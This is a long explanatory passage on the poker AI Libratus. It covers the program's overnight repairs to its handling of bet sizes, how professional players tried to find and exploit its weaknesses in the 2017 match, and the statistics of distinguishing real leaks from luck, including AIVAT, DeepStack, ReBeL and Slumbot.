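To make its repairs, the self-improver used the professionals' bets only to decide which sizes to study, then searched for a response that would hold up against anyone who used those sizes. It did not model the professionals or look for mistakes in their play.

Spice (2017) explains in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* that the module analysed the opponents' bets to find holes in Libratus's own strategy. The developers did not tell Libratus to reraise or fold more often, and all four professionals faced the same program. Sandholm calls the improvements universal for this reason.

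Libratus ignored much of what a human opponent would have studied. It never used information about the professionals' cards, even when a showdown revealed them. The developers had also agreed with the players that it would not use their timing, although the players could look for patterns in its timing.

Sandholm and Brown slightly overstated their case when they said that Libratus did not look at statistics on its opponents. Libratus counted their bet sizes, and it had to check how common a size was before using an answer computed without a sibling. That check comes close to adapting to an opponent, but Libratus did not use the counts to work out which cards a player held or where he made mistakes.

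### Which weaknesses the repairs could miss

The self-improver ranked bet sizes by use and distance, not by how many chips Libratus lost to them. In the invented example, suppose Libratus lost four chips on each open to 2.25 and half a chip on each open to 2.4. It would lose 1,200 chips a day to the first size and 450 to the second, but the self-improver would repair 2.4 first.

Sandholm described the selection more generously in an interview with Eadicicco (2017), *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*. He said that Libratus identified the holes that were biggest and that opponents exploited most often. In the published method, however, "biggest" could only mean furthest from a known size. Measuring how many chips Libratus lost through each hole would have been very difficult, because a day's play gave only a few hundred hands for each size, and luck would have hidden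 a difference of a few chips. Frequency was also a reasonable clue, because professionals would use a size more if they thought it was working. If they were wrong, the repair would still do no harm.

The self-improver was also limited by speed. At three sizes a night, it could add at most 57 over the 19 nights between the 20 days of play. That is plenty for opening raises alone. If the useful opens lie between two and four big blinds, and the program already has a size every half blind, four more sizes would halve all the gaps. But the opponent can also choose an unusual reraise, and each reraise can follow several different opens, so five opens and five reraises make 25 combinations. The professionals could also use a new size for at least the rest of the day before Libratus had an answer to it.

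The repairs also dealt only with errors from rounding a bet to a size in the blueprint. If the blueprint misplayed a hand against a size it already included, the self-improver would not select that size, however often the professionals used it, because the distance to the nearest known size was zero.

The developers' accounts differ on whether the repairs covered the flop. In their *Science* article, published online in December 2017, Brown and Sandholm write that Libratus analysed bet sizes in the first betting round. Soon after the match, Brown had told Pempus that the program learned to respond better to unusual sizes preflop and on the flop. The developers' short paper describes rounding in both rounds. They wrote a second short paper, also with the main title *Libratus*, for a demonstration of the program. Neither paper limits the repairs to one round.

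The difference may partly come from loose wording. Adding a new preflop size meant computing what to do afterwards, including on the flop, so a preflop repair would improve some of the program's flop play but would not give it an exact answer to an unusual flop bet. The *Science* article is more specific about what happened during the match, so it is probably more reliable. If it is right, the professionals could have kept using awkward flop bets throughout the match without Libratus ever repairing its response. They would have gained less than they had from Claudico, because Libratus's strategy already included many flop bet sizes and the program started solving on the turn.

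It is also uncertain how much the overnight repairs strengthened Libratus. Brown credited them with turning the match around after the first week, and Sandholm told Eadicicco that Libratus needed the new algorithms in all three of its parts to win. But the experiments in the *Science* article test only the blueprint and subgame solving, not the self-improver. A match against a program such as Baby Tartanian8 would not have tested the self-improver well, because that program did not search for bet sizes that Libratus handled badly. A 2018 follow-up, *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, identifies nested solving as the key breakthrough behind superhuman play.

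## The 2017 match: what the professionals tried against Libratus

Jason Les and Dong Kim, who were on the team that beat Claudico, returned to the Rivers Casino on 11 January 2017 with two new teammates, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. They played 120,000 hands against Libratus in 20 days and lost by 1,766,250 chips, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. TribLIVE reported that they never led. After six days, though, they had nearly caught up and expected to win.

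Bettors had expected that too. Fortune (2017) put the odds before the match at 4 or 5 to 1 in favour of the humans. Sandholm said on the *Tuomas Sandholm* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had given Libratus about a 50% chance, the same as he had given Claudico. The odds on betting sites moved to about even only after Libratus had won the first three days.

### What the players had to work with

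The match used mirrored cards again. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, one member of each pair played on the casino floor while the other sat in a separate room, and each player now played two hands at once. Each player was guaranteed $20,000 of the $200,000 prize pool, and the four divided the remaining $120,000 according to how far each finished ahead of the worst of them. As in 2015, the team would earn the same total however badly it lost.

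The players started with less information than in 2015, when they could watch one of Claudico's predecessors beforehand. Les told Motherboard (2017) that this time there was nothing to observe or study. The players had to do all their probing during the match, losing chips in the process.

The four professionals did most of their analysis at night. According to Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros*, the university gave them data on the hands they had played, and they went through it every evening looking for a winning strategy. Chou told Spice and Allen (2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*) that the work was a team effort and that the four shared notes and tips each day.

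Neither Engadget nor Brown and Sandholm's paper mentions whether this data showed Libratus's cards when a hand ended in a fold. If it did not, the players could count how often Libratus folded to a particular bet but not see which hands it folded. As in 2015, though, the cards were mirrored, so partners could work out the folded hands by comparing their own. No public account describes them doing this, but the missing cards probably weren't the main obstacle.

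The lack of live statistics was a bigger problem. At home, the players used a heads-up display (HUD), software that shows running statistics on an opponent, such as how often they fold to a reraise. In Pittsburgh, the screen showed only the betting in the current hand. McAulay told Engadget that without the numbers "you don't know if you're being paranoid or not." If a player suspected Libratus had begun to fold less, the team would carry on as before, check the hands that night and then change the plan. McAulay said this cost them a lot of money.

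It also put the players on the same daily schedule as Libratus's self-improver. By the time they confirmed in the evening that a bet size worked, the supercomputer might already be computing a response to it. With a HUD, they might have confirmed the size during play and used it for the rest of the afternoon.

### The score

Libratus won each of the first three days. The humans then cut the deficit by about 40,000 chips on day four and had another very good day on day six. The South China Morning Post's *The world’s best poker bot is learning, now crushing humanity again* reports a deficit of $193,000 at an early stage and $51,000 after day six, when Kim was $33,000 ahead. The table is based on the assumptions that the $193,000 figure dates from the end of day three and that the players kept a steady pace over the first nine days.

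| End of | Hands played | Libratus's lead (chips) | Libratus's win rate since the previous row (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | about 16,400 | about 193,000 | +12 |
| Day 6 | about 32,800 | about 51,000 | −9 |
| Day 9 | 49,240 | 459,154 | +25 |
| Day 20 | 120,000 | 1,766,250 | +18 |

Reports disagree about the size of Libratus's lead midway through the match. Engadget put it at $750,000 as the third week began, while SiliconANGLE (2017) put it at almost $1 million already on 24 January, the fourteenth day.

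The final result is much less doubtful than the one in 2015. Brown and Sandholm calculate a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that two equally strong sides would produce a margin this large about once in 5,000 matches. This implies a standard error of about 4 bb/100, so Libratus's average edge over these four players was probably between 7 and 22 bb/100. The calculation treats the hands as independent, but they acknowledge that both sides changed their play during the match, so it is only a guide to how much luck mattered.

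By the same calculation, luck would typically move the score by around 175,000 chips in either direction over three days. That is more than the humans won back between days three and six.

### The opening sizes

The players found one real weakness, the rounding problem with opening sizes such as 2.75 big blinds. Brown told Pempus that the players had noticed Libratus responding badly to particular opening sizes.

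Brown is the only public source for this leak, and he did not list the bet sizes or estimate how many chips Libratus lost because of them. But he could inspect the program and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in it.

This leak was unusually easy to search for. The dealer can open on every hand, so each player had about 750 chances a day to try a size. Opening to 2.75 big blinds instead of 2.5 costs almost nothing if it doesn't help, and any gain does not depend on which shared cards come later. By comparison, a player who suspected that Libratus misplayed a certain type of flop might wait hours to see another.

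Good luck probably accounted for much of the humans' recovery on days four to six, which was too large for this discovery alone to explain. They went from losing about 12 chips a hand to winning about 9. They were the dealer in half of the hands, so if better opens had caused the whole change, each one would have had to earn about 41 extra chips. Rounding 2.75 big blinds to 3 misstates the bet by only 25 chips. Some sizes may have worked better than that example, and the players may have improved in other ways.

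### A day of constant reraises

On the night after day six, the team thought it had found a better weakness to exploit, because the data suggested that Libratus played badly against three-bets of one particular size. The next day, all four players made that reraise with nearly every hand. Kim told Engadget that they reraised "all of our hands", while Brown put it at 80%. Kim called it a crazy strategy that they would never use online.

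The plan was reasonable if the weakness existed. An opponent who notices a player reraising with every hand will start to fight back, but Libratus would not adjust before the evening. The professionals could therefore reraise freely all day, and their only risk was that their estimate of the weakness was wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive such a plan is. Libratus opens to 250 chips, and a player in the big blind with a weak hand reraises to 900. If Libratus folds, the player gains the 350 chips already in the pot. If it continues, the player loses another 500 chips on average.

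| How often Libratus folds | Average result of reraising instead of folding |
|---|---|
| 65% | +52 chips |
| 59% | about 0 |
| 50% | −75 chips |

If the team's data showed Libratus folding 65% of the time when the real rate was 50%, a reraise that seemed to earn half a big blind would really lose three-quarters of one. If the four players made 1,200 such reraises in a day, they would lose 90,000 chips.

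They lost heavily. Les told Engadget that the team had a reason to believe in that size and "just fired off all day doing that". He and Kim also said they had been unlucky. Brown told Pempus that the weakness had never existed and that noise in the hands the players had seen so far had misled them.

Brown and the players could both be right, because the players could have had both a bad plan and bad cards, and reraising builds large pots that magnify any luck. Neither side raised another possibility. If the players had already used that size often by day six, the self-improver might have selected it for repair on the same night that they decided to rely on it. A real weakness would then have shrunk between the time they measured it and the time they attacked it. Brown's explanation is still the most likely, since he knew which sizes the program had repaired, but he said only that he did not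 think the vulnerability was real and gave no measurement.

### Weaknesses that disappeared overnight

The players came to believe that Libratus was learning from them. Chou said that every time they found a weakness, it was gone the next day. Kim was more cautious after the match. *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* (Aupperlee, 2017) reports that he said, in a discussion with the developers, that each hole the team thought it had found had either never existed or been patched.

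The repairs can explain only some of these disappearances. They covered at most three bet sizes a night, all missing from the blueprint, and Aupperlee adds that large holes sometimes took more than a day to fix. If the players thought, for example, that Libratus bluffed too much on the river one day and stopped doing so the next, the self-improver was not the reason.

A suspected weakness can also disappear when the program has not changed. Players who look through several days of hands for the bet that has worked best will tend to pick one that has also been lucky. Its results will usually be worse the next day, which to the players looks the same as a repair to the program.

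When the players found a real weakness, exploiting it made a repair more likely, because the self-improver gave priority to the bet sizes they used most. Opening to 2.75 big blinds all day, for example, made the program more likely to improve its response to that size. The team could have tried to hide a good size by using three stranger ones just as often, so that the repairs went to those instead. There is no sign that they tried this, and their theories at the time suggest they did not know how the program chose which sizes to repair.

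Engadget describes two of those theories, both of them wrong. Some players thought Libratus was playing each of them differently, and others thought it was adapting to their styles during play. All four faced the same program, and Sandholm explained on the podcast that his group had methods for modelling opponents but he had decided not to use them. He thought the professionals had too few weaknesses to exploit and were the world's leading experts at exploiting opponents who tried to exploit them.

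The players' results were far enough apart to give them some reason to think they were facing different opponents. Kim, the most successful, lost about 86,000 chips, or 3 bb/100. Communications of the ACM lists McAulay second and Chou third, which leaves Les last. Working backwards through the prize formula from Kim's prize of about $75,000 puts Les's loss at roughly 870,000 chips, or 29 bb/100, about half of the team's total. But each had played only 30,000 hands, and luck could produce most of the gap between Kim and Les.

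Libratus's style also made it hard to tell whether anything had changed. Kim said in a Reddit interview, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*, that human players usually have one or two bet sizes in a situation, while Libratus mixed perhaps 10 or 15. Sandholm and Brown said its bets ranged from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot, while a typical human bets between half the pot and the full pot. A player who saw several of these sizes in one afternoon, each varying slightly from hand to hand, might well think the program had switched strategy. According to Nautilus, Kim said halfway through the match that he felt as if Libratus could see his cards.

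SiliconANGLE mentioned speculation that the developers were changing the program's behaviour themselves. They had done so with Claudico in 2015, when they removed its largest river bets, but Brown said they gave Libratus no such instructions. Communications of the ACM later reported, incorrectly, that Libratus constantly evaluated how well its strategies were working and changed the unproductive ones. In the published method, the self-improver's changes did not depend on whether Libratus was winning or losing.

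### What turned the match?

Brown told Pempus that the overnight training closed the gaps and "that's why you saw things turn around after the first week". The timing fits, because the players found the opening sizes during that week, and if the worst gaps took more than one night to repair, the benefit would have appeared at about the time the results turned around.

But Libratus also repaired its strategy on the nights before days four and six, when the humans did best. And if it was 193,000 chips ahead after three days, it had been winning about 12 bb/100 with only two nights of repairs, which covered at most six bet sizes. This rate is close to its average for the whole match. Libratus seems to have been well ahead of the professionals from the beginning. If so, the results from days four to six need the most explanation.

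The day of reraising is another possible explanation for the slide, which began that day. It could account for a large loss on day seven and perhaps some discouragement afterwards, but not for why Libratus kept winning at 18 bb/100 for the last 11 days, long after the team had given up the plan.

Several observers suspected that the professionals were fatigued. The Verge Today described playing poker for ten hours a day over 20 days as exhausting and demoralising. In New Equipment Digest's *AI Dominance No Bluff; Beats World's Best Poker Players*, Michael Bowling, whose group had built the rival program DeepStack, agreed that Libratus's opponents were better than DeepStack's but questioned whether they had been at their best. Chou said in a university video quoted by GeekWire that searching for weaknesses had itself been taxing.

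The clearest evidence of tiredness comes from the end of the match. After the penultimate day, Kim told Engadget that he had played very badly the day before, making many big mistakes because he was upset. By then the players planned just to get through the remaining hands quickly. This probably added to the final margin, but the match had turned almost two weeks earlier. If tiredness had been the main cause, Libratus should have won faster as the days went by, and there is no sign of that in the score after day nine.

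Chance is harder to rule out as the explanation. Libratus won about 1.6 bb/100 in the first six days and 19.7 in the other 14. If its true edge had been constant, a difference that large between two periods chosen in advance would occur about one time in 20. But people divide the match after day six because that is when the humans came closest, and any long match has a point at which the losing side was doing best. The evidence that anything changed is therefore weaker than it would be if the periods had been chosen in advance.

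The repairs almost certainly helped, since they corrected a leak that Brown says was substantial and that the players had already found. How much they helped is unknown because Libratus never played these professionals without its self-improver, and a further test was unlikely. Sandholm and Brown wrote in December 2017 that even matches against other programs would be expensive and that they saw no point in them. Comparing what the humans won with each opening size before and after its repair would have been easier, but a few hundred hands per size would have left a wide margin of error.

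### How much was left to find

Pempus asked Brown how far Libratus was from perfect play. Brown replied that nobody knew, because the calculation would take an enormous amount of computing and the developers had not done it. He guessed that a perfect player would beat Libratus by about 15 bb/100, but thought the figure could be anywhere from 5 to 50.

Brown's guess of 15 is almost exactly the margin by which Libratus beat the professionals, and even the bottom of his range is as much as a strong professional aims to win. If he was right, Libratus could have been beaten by at least that much, but the professionals searched for weaknesses for 20 days and, according to The Christian Science Monitor, never found a consistent way to win.

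Brown's guess also assumes an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy and does not target Libratus's mistakes. Libratus's exploitability, which is what a best response would win from it, is at least as high and possibly far higher. In the limit game, Cepheus won less than a tenth as much from Polaris as a best response would have. Nobody has shown that a similar ratio holds for Libratus, but if it did, a best response would win around 150 bb/100, twice what a player loses by folding every hand.

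In the same interview, Brown said that Libratus had won because it had no vulnerabilities that the humans could exploit. He thought it still made errors, and that there might be room for improvement in how it chose its own bet sizes. He saw no more to gain from handling blockers better, because Libratus already treated every hand separately on the turn and river.

A human would struggle to find an error of that sort. Suppose Libratus bets 500 chips when betting 650 would earn it five more chips on average. The bet looks normal, and the opponent can't punish it because Libratus only misses out on chips it could have won. To recognise the mistake, a player would have to know that 650 was better, and by how much. Yet five chips a hand is 5 bb/100, the bottom of Brown's range.

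## How many hands it takes to tell a leak from luck

Brown thought noise had misled the professionals into reraising Libratus constantly for a day. This is plausible, because luck affects each hand so much that even a large leak can take thousands of attempts to show up in the score. The sample sizes that follow are calculations from the published results, not figures from either team.

### How much a single hand varies

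The standard deviation measures how far a typical hand's result is from the average. Over many hands, luck partly cancels out. The uncertainty in the average, called the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of hands. A match's margin and statistical significance are therefore enough to estimate the standard deviation.

The p-value Brown and Sandholm reported for the Libratus match implies a standard error of about 0.04 big blinds per hand. Multiplying by the square root of the 120,000 hands played gives a standard deviation of 13.7 big blinds per hand, or 14.4 if the p-value covers only luck in Libratus's favour. Claudico's loss was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, which implies a standard deviation between 13 and 16. A standard deviation of about 14 big blinds, or 1,400 chips, fits both matches.

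A few large pots produce most of this variation. If two players with equal chances of winning go all-in for 200 big blinds each, that one hand adds as much luck to the score as about 200 average hands.

### How often a bet has to come up

Suppose a player finds a bet that gains g big blinds on average each time. For that gain to be distinguishable from zero at the 95% level, it has to be 1.96 standard errors, so the player must use the bet about

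n = (1.96 × 14 / g)²

times.

| Average gain per use (bb) | Uses before the gain equals 1.96 standard errors | Uses for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 380 |
| 1 | 750 | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 6,200 |
| 0.1 | 75,000 | 154,000 |
| 0.05 | 300,000 | 615,000 |

The middle column is optimistic because, after that many uses, the player has only an even chance of detecting the gain. Luck pushes the measured result below its true value half the time. The last row shows a professional's target win rate of 5 bb/100. Confirming it would take more than twice as many hands as were played in the whole Libratus match.

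The professionals would have needed to open 75,000 times to detect a gain of 0.1 big blinds per open from their winnings, but they had only 60,000 chances to open in 2017. Comparing two opening sizes takes even more hands, because the results of both are uncertain. The team would have had to use each size about 150,000 times to tell which was better by 0.1 big blinds.

The day of reraises was also too short for a reliable test. The team played about 6,000 hands a day and was in the big blind for half of them, so it had at most 3,000 chances to three-bet, even if Libratus opened every time. If each reraise had gained half a big blind, the team would have had only an even chance of confirming the gain in a full day. Reraised pots are larger than average, and if the standard deviation of their results were twice as large, the team would have needed 12,000 reraises, or at least four days, for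 the same chance.

### Many suspicions and many checks

The more bet sizes the professionals tested, the more likely one was to look profitable by luck. Suppose a team tests 20 bet sizes that gain nothing, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

If the team uses each of the 20 sizes 300 times, the luckiest size will appear to win about 1.5 big blinds per use on average. That is three times the gain that would take 3,000 uses to confirm.

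One safeguard is to require stronger evidence for each size. If a size would pass the test by luck alone only one time in 400, the chance of any false alarm among the 20 sizes falls back to about 5%. But confirming a gain of half a big blind then takes about 7,200 uses instead of 3,000. Another safeguard is to choose a size using hands already played and test it only on new ones. The day of reraises was a test of this kind, but the team made it expensive by reraising with nearly every hand before it had any new evidence.

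Checking the same bet every night causes further false alarms, because a lucky streak has more chances to pass the test. With 20 equally spaced checks at the 5% level, luck will make a harmless bet look like a winner or a loser at least once about a quarter of the time. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated a leaderboard for poker programs where an evaluator watched the results continuously and stopped at the first favourable moment. In 61% of cases, the evaluator reported an advantage that did not exist. Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a wider interval that remains valid however often someone checks it. Recomputing the results with this wider interval overturned nearly all the false claims.

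### Counting folds instead of chips

Players can learn faster by tracking what a program does than by tracking how much they win from it. In the earlier hypothetical example, a reraise with a weak hand broke even if Libratus folded 59% of the time and gained about half a big blind if it folded 65%. It would take about 3,000 reraises to detect that gain from winnings, but only about 250 to tell the two folding rates apart. Folding rates take fewer hands to measure because each response is either a fold or not, so a few enormous pots can't dominate the count.

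This may be how the team noticed that Libratus responded poorly to certain opening bet sizes. They could have seen the weakness long before it was visible in their winnings.

However, the break-even rate depends on how much the player loses when the program does not fold. The example assumed a loss of 500 chips, but if the loss were 650, a folding rate of 65% would only break even. To measure this loss to within 150 chips, the players would need about 1,300 reraises that Libratus did not fold to, if the standard deviation in those pots were twice the average. At a folding rate of 65%, they would have to reraise about 3,800 times to get that many.

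Programs can use the same approach. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) studies programs that count an opponent's actions and exploit a tendency only after a confidence sequence confirms it.

### What mirrored cards and folded hands add

Mirrored cards remove some of the luck from a match. In Ganzfried's example, one human holds a pair of aces against the computer's pair of kings and wins $5,000. The human's partner holds the kings against the computer's aces and loses $10,000. The first result alone would suggest that the human outplayed the computer, but the computer is $5,000 ahead over the two hands.

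Mirroring helps less in judging a particular bet, because the two hands often develop differently. If one partner reraises and the program folds, while the other partner's hand continues to the river, the second result includes luck from five shared cards that never affected the first. The published significance levels also don't show how much mirroring reduced the variation. Brown and Sandholm's calculation treats the hands as independent, so it may not include the full benefit.

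Knowing which cards the program folded would help more. A program that folds 65% of the time over a few hundred hands may simply have been dealt many weak cards. Players who know its cards can estimate how it plays each hand and weight those estimates by how often each hand should occur. For example, if the program folds a pair of fives ten times out of ten, its true folding rate with that hand is probably above 74%.

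A leak in how a program plays one particular hand is hard to tell from luck because each hand is rare. A player gets a pair of fives once in 221 deals, so even 3,000 reraises would include that hand only about 14 times. Grouping similar hands gives larger samples, but it can hide a mistake that affects only one hand.

### Using the program's strategy to remove luck

A researcher who has the program's strategy can remove much more luck with the action-informed value assessment tool, or AIVAT. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes how the tool corrects for the cards and for the program's own random choices.

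Suppose a program bluffs with a certain hand 30% of the time and checks otherwise. This time the opponent has a very strong hand, so a bluff would lose 1,000 chips and a check would lose nothing. The program's strategy loses 300 chips on average here. If the program bluffs, AIVAT adds 700 chips to its result, and if it checks, AIVAT subtracts 300. The adjusted result is a loss of 300 either way. The corrections average zero, since 30% of 700 equals 70% of 300.

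AIVAT handles cards in a similar way. If a river card raises the estimated value of the program's hand from 300 chips to 1,800, AIVAT subtracts the lucky 1,500. It also averages over the other private hands the program could have held, because the opponent could not see the program's cards and would have acted the same way against any of them.

AIVAT gives the right answer on average even if its value estimates are inaccurate. Poor estimates only leave more luck in the result. With estimates from a very crude abstraction, Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation by 68% in games between programs, so they needed about a tenth as many hands.

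But the evaluator has to choose the estimates before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), Juho Kim (a computer scientist, not the poker player Dong Kim) and Sandholm deliberately broke this rule with 10,000 hands played by Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's later program for six-player poker. By tuning the estimates to the hands, they made all 14 participants appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/hand, which is impossible because every chip won is a chip someone else lost. With other estimates, they could "prove" from the same hands both that every participant had won and that every participant had lost.

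The professionals could not use the full method because they did not know the program's strategy. An evaluator without the strategy can correct only for luck in the cards. In Burch and colleagues' tests, this correction reduced the standard deviation by 18%, so about a third fewer hands were needed for the same precision. For Pluribus, correcting only for the cards lowered the standard error from 88 to 85 mbb/hand, while Brown and Sandholm, who had its strategy, lowered it to 25.

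### DeepStack's matches with professionals

The clearest demonstration of AIVAT with human players comes from DeepStack. The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries, who played 44,852 hands against the program between 7 November and 12 December 2016. The organisers asked each player for 3,000 hands, and 11 completed them. The top three finishers won prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Moravčík and colleagues ranked the players by AIVAT, so a player could not win a prize just by getting good cards.

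The table gives DeepStack's winnings in mbb/hand with 95% confidence intervals. The four players shown all completed 3,000 hands.

| Opponent | From chips won | After AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
| Phil Laak | 774 ± 677 | 212 ± 143 |
| Muskan Sethi | 2,144 ± 1,019 | 1,009 ± 184 |
| All 33 professionals | 492 ± 220 | 486 ± 40 |

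Sturc won at ten times a professional's target rate, but by AIVAT's estimate he had been lucky and was slightly worse than DeepStack. Laak, who had played Polaris in 2007, lost more than three times as much as he should have by AIVAT's estimate. DeepStack's lead was statistically significant against four of the 11 players who finished when measured by chips alone, and against all of them except Sturc when measured with AIVAT.

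Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so the same conclusion could be reached with 44 times fewer hands. The rounded intervals for the whole group imply a reduction closer to 30 times. With the smaller reduction, detecting a gain of half a big blind would take about 100 uses instead of 3,000, and detecting a gain of a tenth of a big blind would take about 2,500 instead of 75,000.

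The same researchers note that DeepStack reached significant results after a few hours of play per person, while Libratus needed nearly three weeks. AIVAT explains only part of this difference. DeepStack's winning margin was more than three times as large as Libratus's, which by itself cuts the number of hands required by a factor of about 11. Even without AIVAT, DeepStack's overall lead was more than four standard errors from zero.

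The standard deviation can be higher than 14 big blinds per hand. The unadjusted results imply about 24 for the whole group, and between 16 and 28 for the individual players who finished. At 24, detecting a gain of half a big blind would take nearly 9,000 uses instead of 3,000.

DeepStack also played 28 tournament matches against professionals, each lasting until one player had no chips left. It won 14 and lost 14, which is weak evidence of who was better. DeepStack's chance of winning such a match, estimated with AIVAT, was 59%, give or take 1.8 percentage points.

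More recent results show a similar benefit. In Li and colleagues' study of 71,439 hands played by 15 poker agents based on language models, AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. With AIVAT, it took a median of 57 hands to estimate a win rate to within half a big blind. None of the 15 agents' unadjusted results reached that precision in 4,000 to 5,000 hands. At such small sample sizes, however, the confidence sequence gave false positives 12% of the time with AIVAT instead of the intended 5%.

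### Leaks that one hand reveals

Some mistakes are obvious without any of these statistics, such as Claudico's fold on the turn with about three-quarters of its stack already in the pot. Randomisation does not justify such a fold, because a good strategy randomises only between actions of about equal value.

But a single bad fold gives little idea of what the leak is worth. If a player makes the same raise 100 times and the program makes one obvious mistake in response, the true rate could be from about one in 4,000 to one in 18. At the lower rate, the player might use the raise throughout a match and never see the mistake again.

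## People and learned opponents against later programs, 2017 to 2026

About two months after Libratus won in Pittsburgh, a version of it called Lengpudashi, or "cold poker master", played a team of six Chinese players in a five-day exhibition on the island of Hainan. Alan Du, a Shanghai venture capitalist and amateur player who had won an event at the 2016 World Series of Poker, led the team. TechCentral reported that it included engineers, computer scientists and investors, who hoped to win by using their knowledge of game theory and artificial intelligence, since professional experience had failed.

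The six Chinese players lost by a combined 792,327 chips over 36,000 hands, or 22 big blinds per 100 hands (Spice, *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Chinese Poker Players*, 2017). Each of the six finished behind (Caixin, *China's Star Poker Players Fold Against Smart Machine*, 2017).

Game theory can help a player make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't show which bet sizes a particular program handles badly. The players would have had to test that at the table, and they had little time. Each played about 6,000 hands, two at a time for ten hours a day, with four nights in between. The team was the dealer in about 18,000 hands, which was enough to confirm a few opening sizes that gained half a big blind each time, but far too few to confirm a gain of a tenth of a big blind. The reports don't mention any hand data for the players to study or any weakness they found. One player, Xu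 Chaojun, told Caixin that the hardest part was controlling his emotions.

*Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Takes on Chinese Poker Players* (Spice, 2017) quotes Sandholm calling the event an exhibition rather than a scientific experiment, because it had relatively few hands. If results varied as much per hand as in the Pittsburgh matches, the standard error was about 7 bb/100. Lengpudashi's lead was therefore probably not just luck, but luck could easily explain the gap between its margin and Libratus's 14.7 bb/100, so the result doesn't show that the engineers did worse than the professionals.

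### Dong Kim against ReBeL

Kim, who had lost the least to Libratus, later played 7,500 hands against ReBeL, which Brown and others built at Facebook and described in 2020. ReBeL solves the current betting round during play and uses a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth after that. It treats every hand separately, so it could not have the leaks that card grouping caused in the older programs.

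Kim lost 16.5 bb/100 after a correction for luck (standard error 6.9) and 35.8 bb/100 before it (standard error 18.8). The corrected result is fairly good evidence that ReBeL was the better player, but the match provides much less evidence about whether it had weaknesses.

Kim played from home on his own schedule, so he could have studied between sessions. But he was the dealer in only about 3,750 hands. To confirm from his winnings that an opening size gained half a big blind, he would have had to use that size almost every time. ReBeL stored and reused its solutions to preflop situations, so a preflop weakness would have lasted the whole match. Its developers did not report that Kim found one.

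His pay gave him mixed incentives to search for weaknesses. He received a dollar per hand, plus or minus five cents for each bb/100 that he won or lost, with a minimum of 75 cents and a maximum of two dollars. Once he was losing by more than 5 bb/100, he could try risky experiments without reducing his pay, but small improvements did not raise it. The developers based his pay on the luck-corrected score, which would have been the quickest way for him to judge whether a tactic was working, but he did not know precisely how he was doing during the match.

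### Slumbot, a target anyone can play

Eric Jackson's Slumbot, which won the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition, is much easier to search for weaknesses because anyone can play it on a public website. In 2021, Jackson released an interface that lets other programs play it too. Slumbot looks up its actions in a precomputed table and has no overnight repairs, so a weakness found one week should still be there the next.

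Slumbot almost certainly has large leaks. Local best response (LBR) won about 4,000 mbb/hand from the 2016 version, and *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) says that the current version's limited list of bet sizes leaves it open to exploitation. Yet there seems to be no published account of a person finding a particular leak in Slumbot and then showing a profit from it. People may well have done so privately, since a hobbyist has little reason to write up a leak.

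The closest thing to a documented case is a program that follows rules written by skilled players in the *OpenHoldem* research group. The rules cover about a million situations and take up tens of thousands of lines of code. The program beat Slumbot by 57 mbb/hand over 100,000 hands, after a correction for luck. The researchers were not surprised, because they knew that programs like Slumbot were exploitable.

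Still, they did not say they had aimed the rules at Slumbot's weaknesses, and good general play could produce the same result. The rules also won only about 1.4% of what LBR had won from the earlier version. Even if all 57 mbb/hand came from leaks, the rules missed most of what an opponent with full knowledge could win.

### How an opponent learns a best response

An opponent trained by reinforcement learning has the opposite strengths to LBR, which uses a program's probabilities but looks only one action ahead. The learner doesn't need the target's probabilities, only the ability to play against it. It starts by playing roughly at random and, over a very large number of hands, gradually comes to favor the actions that have won the most chips. The target's strategy stays fixed, so the learner can treat it as part of the rules of the game, like the shuffling of the cards. *OpenHoldem* describes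 this method as one of its tests.

Against the player who always calls, a learned opponent can win more than LBR, which went all-in too early. In an invented example, on the flop, the learner has a 55% chance of winning the hand and 200 big blinds to bet. Going all-in immediately earns 20 big blinds on average. By the river, its chance of winning will be either 80% or 30%, with equal probability. If it waits and goes all-in only at 80%, it earns an average of 120 big blinds half the time and loses almost nothing otherwise, for an overall average of about 60.

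The learner discovers this backwards, first learning which hands make money when it goes all-in on the river. Hands in which it checked the flop then show better results, because they include those later winnings, so it checks the flop more often without being told to wait. In the same way, it could learn to make an awkward flop raise to profit from the target's wrong pot size on the turn, which LBR cannot plan to do.

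Timbers and colleagues added search to this kind of learning. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, simulates many ways the hand could continue before the learner acts. In each simulation, the target gets private cards that fit the play so far and plays them according to its own strategy. Neural networks guide which of the learner's actions the search tries and estimate the value of positions it does not play out. The search results are then used to train the networks. This makes better use of each hand than learning from results alone, but the researcher needs a copy of the target whose strategy can be queried in situations that never came up at the table.

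Unlike LBR, the method of Timbers and colleagues does not rely on the poker-specific assumption that betting is about to stop. They demonstrated it in several two-player games, against opponents that included programs modelled on the chess and Go program AlphaZero. However, there seem to be no published results from using a learned best response against the strongest no-limit hold'em programs.

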